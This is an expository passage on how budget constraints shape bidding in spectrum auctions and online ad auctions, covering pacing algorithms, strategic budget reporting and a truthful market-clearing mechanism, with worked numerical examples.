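These patterns are consistent with budgets but do not prove that they exist, because a firm with plenty of money would bid the same way if its demand fell in proportion to the price. Some bidders also behaved differently. In 2006 a consortium of satellite television companies reduced its exposure from $2.0 billion to $0.2 billion in a single round and then left without buying anything. Bulow and colleagues have inside knowledge of one bidder in that auction, because they advised SpectrumCo, a consortium of cable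 companies. By round 15 SpectrumCo could see that bidders were committing so much of the available money to the large regional licences that the smaller ones would sell at a discount. It moved to the smaller licences and paid less than $2.4 billion for spectrum that would have cost more than $3.5 billion at the prices its largest rivals paid.

Bulow and colleagues also show why a bidder with a budget does badly if it reports the most it can pay. Suppose a bidder has $150 million and values licence A at $200 million and licence B at $100 million. In a Vickrey auction, which extends the sealed-bid second-price auction to several goods, it would bid $150 million for A, $100 million for B and $150 million for the pair. These bids imply that B is worth nothing to a bidder who already has A, so the bidder would never win both, even if each cost only $10 million. In an ascending auction the bidder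 can respond to prices, and would ideally like A to reach $125 million just as B reaches $25 million. At those prices it can just afford both licences and would gain $75 million from each.

It is less clear why large companies have binding budgets. Raising billions of dollars takes time, so a firm has to arrange the money before the auction. Bulow and colleagues suggest that a firm may also set a budget because its bidding team knows more about the relative values of licences than about their absolute value. One successful bidder estimated before an auction that a Chicago licence was worth $30 per person covered, plus or minus $60. A limit on total spending keeps the team focused on which licences are the best buys. This explanation resembles Burkett's model, in which a firm uses a budget to control its own bidder.

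### Hard and soft budgets in the C-block sale

The FCC's C-block auction for smaller firms ran from 18 December 1995 to 6 May 1996 and offered one licence in each of 493 areas, according to *Synergies in Wireless Telephony*. Winners received a 25 per cent discount and had to pay only 10 per cent of the discounted price upfront. A firm with $10 million in cash could therefore bid $133 million, or $100 million after the discount. An observer quoted in RCR Wireless' *PCS BIDS TOP $5B AS COMPETITION SURGES* thought that bidders were prepared to commit up to ten times the money they had. He calculated that the present value of their bids was about a third of face value.

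The payment terms turned bidders' cash limits into soft budgets. In Zheng's model, cheap credit favours the bidder with the least to lose, who is also the most likely to go bankrupt. After the C-block sale, some winners could not finance their licences. Bertha Coffin, the president of Kansas PCS, had run a small local telephone company before bidding. RCR Wireless reported that she blamed the FCC for making it impossible to raise money by selling spectrum in the same area for less than $1 per resident in a second auction.

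The story fits Zheng's prediction, but a general fall in the value of licences after the first auction would also explain it. To tell the two explanations apart, a researcher would need to know each bidder's wealth and what the same firms would have bid if required to pay in cash.

Other bidders stopped at limits they had set in advance. The chief executive of U.S. AirWaves told RCR Wireless that the company left the bidding when prices passed the spending limits in its business plan. He also said that the prices were too high to produce an adequate return, so the limits may have reflected the company's valuation of the licences rather than a hard budget.

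The British auction of third-generation mobile licences in 2000 is just as hard to interpret. When bids for the five licences reached a total of $35 billion, Gregson (2000) reported in *U.K. prices* that bidders appeared to have exceeded their budgets. The bidders may instead have had larger budgets than outsiders thought, or their budgets may have been soft.

Statistical studies of spectrum auctions have often focused on valuations. *Measuring the Efficiency of an FCC Spectrum Auction* (Bajari and Fox, 2005) estimated valuations from the C-block results by assuming that no two bidders could have raised total surplus by exchanging licences. Bajari and Fox describe this as the first structural estimate of a valuation function in an FCC auction, meaning one that infers what the licences were worth to bidders from their behaviour. The assumption can fail when budgets bind. Suppose a firm that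 values a large licence highly can afford only a small one, and a richer firm that values the large licence less wins it. An exchange would raise surplus, but the poorer firm could not pay for it. The method would wrongly imply that the poorer firm had the lower valuation.

### How platforms spend an advertiser's budget

An advertiser on a search engine or social network may take part in millions of auctions during a campaign, each for one opportunity to show an ad. The advertiser gives the platform a budget, and software places the bids. If the software bids the advertiser's full valuation every time, the money may run out early, and the advertiser will miss better opportunities later. Platforms therefore use pacing, which scales bids down so that the money lasts.

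Take an advertiser with a budget of 10 and four second-price auctions. The price in each is the highest rival bid.

| Auction | Value of the ad | Price | Bid scaled by 0.63 | Result with pacing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 4 | 7.56 | Wins |
| 2 | 9 | 6 | 5.67 | Loses |
| 3 | 8 | 3 | 5.04 | Wins |
| 4 | 5 | 3 | 3.15 | Wins |

Without pacing, the advertiser spends its whole budget of 10 on the first two auctions and gets a value of 21. When pacing multiplies every bid by 0.63, the advertiser skips the ad that offers the least value per dollar and gets a value of 25 while still spending exactly 10.

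Aggarwal, Badanidiyuru and colleagues (2024), in *Auto-bidding and Auctions in Online Advertising*, a survey by researchers at Google, give the general rule for an advertiser who maximises profit. The best bid in a second-price auction is

v/(1 + α),

where α is the shadow price of the budget, or the extra profit that one more dollar of budget would bring. Paying p for an ad costs p dollars and also the profit α·p that the same money could have earned elsewhere. The ad is therefore worth buying only if v is at least (1 + α)·p, and this bid wins exactly those ads. In the example, any α between 0.5 and about 0.67 works.

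The software cannot know α in advance because it depends on future prices, so it adjusts as it goes. With a budget B for m auctions, a standard method starts with α = 0 and, after paying p in an auction, replaces it with

max(α + s·(p − B/m), 0),

where s is a small step size. Spending more than the average budget per auction raises α and lowers later bids, and spending less does the opposite. (Aggarwal and colleagues print the bracket with the opposite sign, which would make the software bid more after overspending.) In a result they attribute to Santiago Balseiro and Yonatan Gur, the profit lost compared with perfect foresight grows only with the square root of m when values and prices come from a fixed distribution. With four times as many auctions, the guaranteed limit on the loss per auction is half as large.

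*A Lightweight MPC Bidding Framework for Brand Auction Ads* (2026) describes how some systems use engineering controllers to steer the rate of spending towards a target. *Convergence of Pacing Dynamics in Second-Price Auction Markets* (2026) cites guides to bidding or pacing from Meta, LinkedIn, X and Adobe, so the practice is common.

When all advertisers use software that scales down their bids to fit their budgets, each one's bids change the prices the others face. In a pacing equilibrium, every advertiser stays within budget and the software lowers bids only as far as each budget requires. *Pacing Equilibria in Abstract Mechanisms* (2026) notes that, under standard assumptions, this scaling is also the best each advertiser can do in second-price auctions, but not in first-price auctions. A first-price bidder could often win the same ad with a lower bid, but the software can't lower that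 bid alone because it scales all of the bidder's bids by the same factor.

Aggarwal and colleagues report calculations in which two software bidding agents can end in either of two stable states, depending on where they start, and three agents can cycle forever. Even without convergence, liquid welfare is at least half of its maximum if all advertisers use the method above and aim for profit. Liquid welfare is an efficiency measure that counts each bidder's value only up to their budget.

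### Why the stated budget is a strategic report

A platform's software treats the stated budget as a fact, but the advertiser chooses what to state. Much of the theory of selling ads over time ignores this choice. For example, Balseiro, Besbes and Weintraub (2019), in *Dynamic Mechanism Design with Budget-Constrained Buyers Under Limited Commitment*, assume that the seller sees every buyer's budget, because private budgets already make a single auction significantly harder to analyze. Even with this assumption, they could find only a nearly optimal mechanism. It multiplies each buyer's virtual valuation by a factor that depends on the remaining budgets and gives the ad to the buyer with the highest result.

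Feng, Lucier and Slivkins (2023), in *Strategic Budget Selection in a Competitive Autobidding World*, study advertisers who choose their budgets knowing how the bidding software will respond. The ads sell in first-price auctions, which have an essentially unique pacing equilibrium. If two advertisers compete for one type of ad and report only budgets, each spends its full reported budget and gets a share of the ads proportional to it. An advertiser whose rival has a budget of 1 therefore needs a budget of 9 to get 90 per cent of the ads and 99 to get 99 per cent.

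Advertisers may state budgets far below their true ones. Suppose that all the ads together are worth 100 to one advertiser and 50 to the other, and that each could spend 100. Each states the budget that maximises its profit given the other's choice. In equilibrium the first states 22.2 and the second 11.1, so they get two thirds and one third of the ads. If the first stated its true budget of 100 and the second still stated 11.1, the first would win 90 per cent of the ads but make a loss of 10, because it would pay 100 for ads worth 90.

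The ads in this example produce a total value of 83 instead of 100. Feng, Lucier and Slivkins prove that, when every advertiser's best choice is a single fixed budget, liquid welfare is always at least half of its maximum. If advertisers randomise their budgets or do not know one another's preferences, it is on average at least a quarter of the maximum. When an advertiser gets far fewer ads than it would in the best allocation, prices are high, since otherwise it would have a reason to raise its budget. Other advertisers are therefore paying a lot, and their payments count towards liquid welfare because no one pays more than their ads are worth to them.

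The guarantees cover many kinds of advertiser preferences, including soft budgets and a declining value for additional clicks, but they require the platform to let advertisers state a budget. If advertisers can set only a maximum bid, the loss can grow in proportion to the number of advertisers, because a maximum bid does not protect them against an unexpectedly large bill.

### Advertisers who want volume and a target return

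Many advertisers ask the software to maximise the number or value of sales instead of profit. They set a budget and a target return on spending, τ, which is the least value they will accept on average for each dollar spent. Aggarwal and colleagues write the software's task as maximising the total value of the ads it wins, subject to

total payment ≤ B and total value ≥ τ · total payment.

Bidding software that maximizes sales within a limit on average cost places no value on unspent money. If an advertiser accepts an average cost of $10 per sale and can buy one sale for $4 and another for $16, the software buys both, since the average is exactly $10. An advertiser who valued each sale at $10 and wanted to maximize profit would buy only the first.

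Researchers also often assume that only the budget and the target are private, and that the platform knows the valuations because its software predicts how likely each user is to click or buy. Aggarwal and colleagues repeat one explanation for why firms adopt such targets, that managers use them to control the staff who run the campaigns.

Whether an advertiser of this kind gains by misreporting is the question in Alimohammadi, Mehta and Perlroth (2023), in *Incentive Compatibility in the Auto-bidding World*. They call an auction auto-bidding incentive compatible if, in every equilibrium of the bidding software, an advertiser does best by reporting its true constraint. In their example, two advertisers with budgets of 20 and 49 compete in second-price auctions for four search queries:

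| | Query 1 | Query 2 | Query 3 | Query 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value to advertiser 1 | 2.1 | 40 | 30 | 20 |
| Value to advertiser 2 | 1 | 20 | 25 | 100 |

If both advertisers report honestly, the software can settle on multipliers of 0.7 and 0.91. Advertiser 1 then wins the first two queries for 19.11, and a third would raise its bill to 41.86. If advertiser 1 reports a budget of 10, multipliers of 1 and 0.217 are an equilibrium, in which it wins the first three queries for 10. Its value rises from 42.1 to 72.1, and its payment falls by almost half. Advertiser 1 now bids so much on queries 3 and 4 that winning both would cost its rival 50, just over the rival's budget.

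In this example, Alimohammadi and colleagues describe the second outcome as the only one possible after the lie, but multipliers of 0.54 and 1.1 also pass all their tests and leave advertiser 1 with only the first query. Honest reporting can also win three queries, at multipliers of 1 and 0.43. Lying can therefore do better than honest reporting, but the advertiser cannot count on it. *Risk-Averse and Optimistic Advertiser Incentive Compatibility in Auto-bidding* (2025) proposes a way to rank reports and calls a mechanism incentive compatible if an advertiser never strictly prefers a false report.

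Alimohammadi and colleagues reach firmer conclusions in a model with a continuum of tiny queries:

- First-price and second-price auctions both give some advertisers a reason to misreport when the software bids optimally.
- The same is true of any auction that is truthful for profit-maximising bidders, treats them symmetrically and is unaffected when all bids rise by the same factor.
- A first-price auction is truthful if the software must multiply all of an advertiser's valuations by one number.

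Under the last rule, an advertiser might still gain by splitting one campaign into several with different constraints. Alimohammadi and colleagues also find that two advertisers no longer have a reason to lie when their valuations for different queries are closely aligned, so that both compete hard for every query.

None of these results measures how often advertisers misreport. Aggarwal and colleagues cite one empirical finding, by Negin Golrezaei and colleagues in 2021, that some buyers of online ads behave as if they had a target return. Alimohammadi and colleagues cite work by Juncheng Li and Pingzhong Tang in which advertisers gain by misreporting in second-price auctions, but these are numerical examples, not records of real campaigns. To measure misreporting directly, a researcher would need to know both what an advertiser could have spent and what it told the platform.

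### A market-clearing mechanism for private budgets and targets

A mechanism can be truthful for both a private budget and a private target return if advertisers care only about value. *Mechanism Design via Market Clearing-Prices for Value Maximizers* (Liu, Shen and Wang, 2026) constructs one from a method for finding market-clearing prices.

1. Each advertiser i reports a budget Bᵢ and a target τᵢ. The platform already knows every valuation vᵢⱼ, the value of ad j to advertiser i.
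2. The platform chooses a multiplier wᵢ for each advertiser, no higher than 1/τᵢ. The price of ad j is the highest wᵢ·vᵢⱼ among all advertisers. The platform picks the multipliers that minimise the sum of all prices minus the sum of Bᵢ·ln(wᵢ).
3. The advertiser with the highest wᵢ·vᵢⱼ gets ad j and pays that price. If several tie, the platform divides the ad among them so that the budgets and targets still hold.

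The logarithm pushes multipliers up, more strongly for advertisers with larger budgets, while the sum of prices pushes them down. At the minimum, each advertiser either spends its whole budget or has a multiplier of 1/τᵢ. No advertiser pays more than vᵢⱼ/τᵢ for an ad, so each meets its target return. The result is the same as in a first-price auction where software scales all of an advertiser's valuations by one number.

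Suppose advertiser 1 has a budget of 10 and values ad X at 100 and ad Y at 0. Advertiser 2 has a budget of 50 and values X at 9.9 and Y at 1. Both have a target of 1. The multipliers are 0.1 and 1, so advertiser 1 gets X for 10 and advertiser 2 gets Y for 1. If advertiser 1 reported a budget of 5, it would tie with advertiser 2 at a price of 9.9 and get about half of X. If it reported 12, it would have to pay 12, more than its actual budget.

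Liu and colleagues prove that honest reporting is an optimal strategy when the other advertisers are honest, that the prices are unique, and that revenue is at least half of what a platform could collect if it knew every budget and target. One half is the best possible guarantee for this mechanism. In the example, a platform with that knowledge would sell advertiser 1 a tenth of X for 10 and the rest to advertiser 2, collecting 19.9 in total. The mechanism collects only 11 because it gives an advertiser with a small budget and a high valuation more of the ads than is needed to use up its budget.

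Platforms cannot solve this problem for a whole campaign in advance, because they don't know which ads will be available. Liu and colleagues therefore give a version that runs as the ads arrive. After each auction, an advertiser's multiplier becomes its average budget per auction divided by the average value it has won per auction, within fixed limits. With a budget of 0.5 per auction and an average value of 2, the multiplier is 0.25. Over m auctions, the loss in revenue and in each advertiser's value grows slightly faster than the square root of m. This guarantee assumes that valuations are random draws from continuous distributions, but real traffic varies with the time of day and the season.

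The mechanism also relies on the platform's predictions of value, and Liu and colleagues assume that no single advertiser could buy everything for sale. Truthfulness depends most on the assumption that advertisers have no use for unspent money. If advertiser 2 valued X at only 4 in the example, advertiser 1 would still pay its whole budget of 10 for it. By reporting a budget slightly above 4, advertiser 1 could get the same ad and keep almost 6. An advertiser that only wants volume gains nothing from that saving, but one that also cares about profit would understate its budget.
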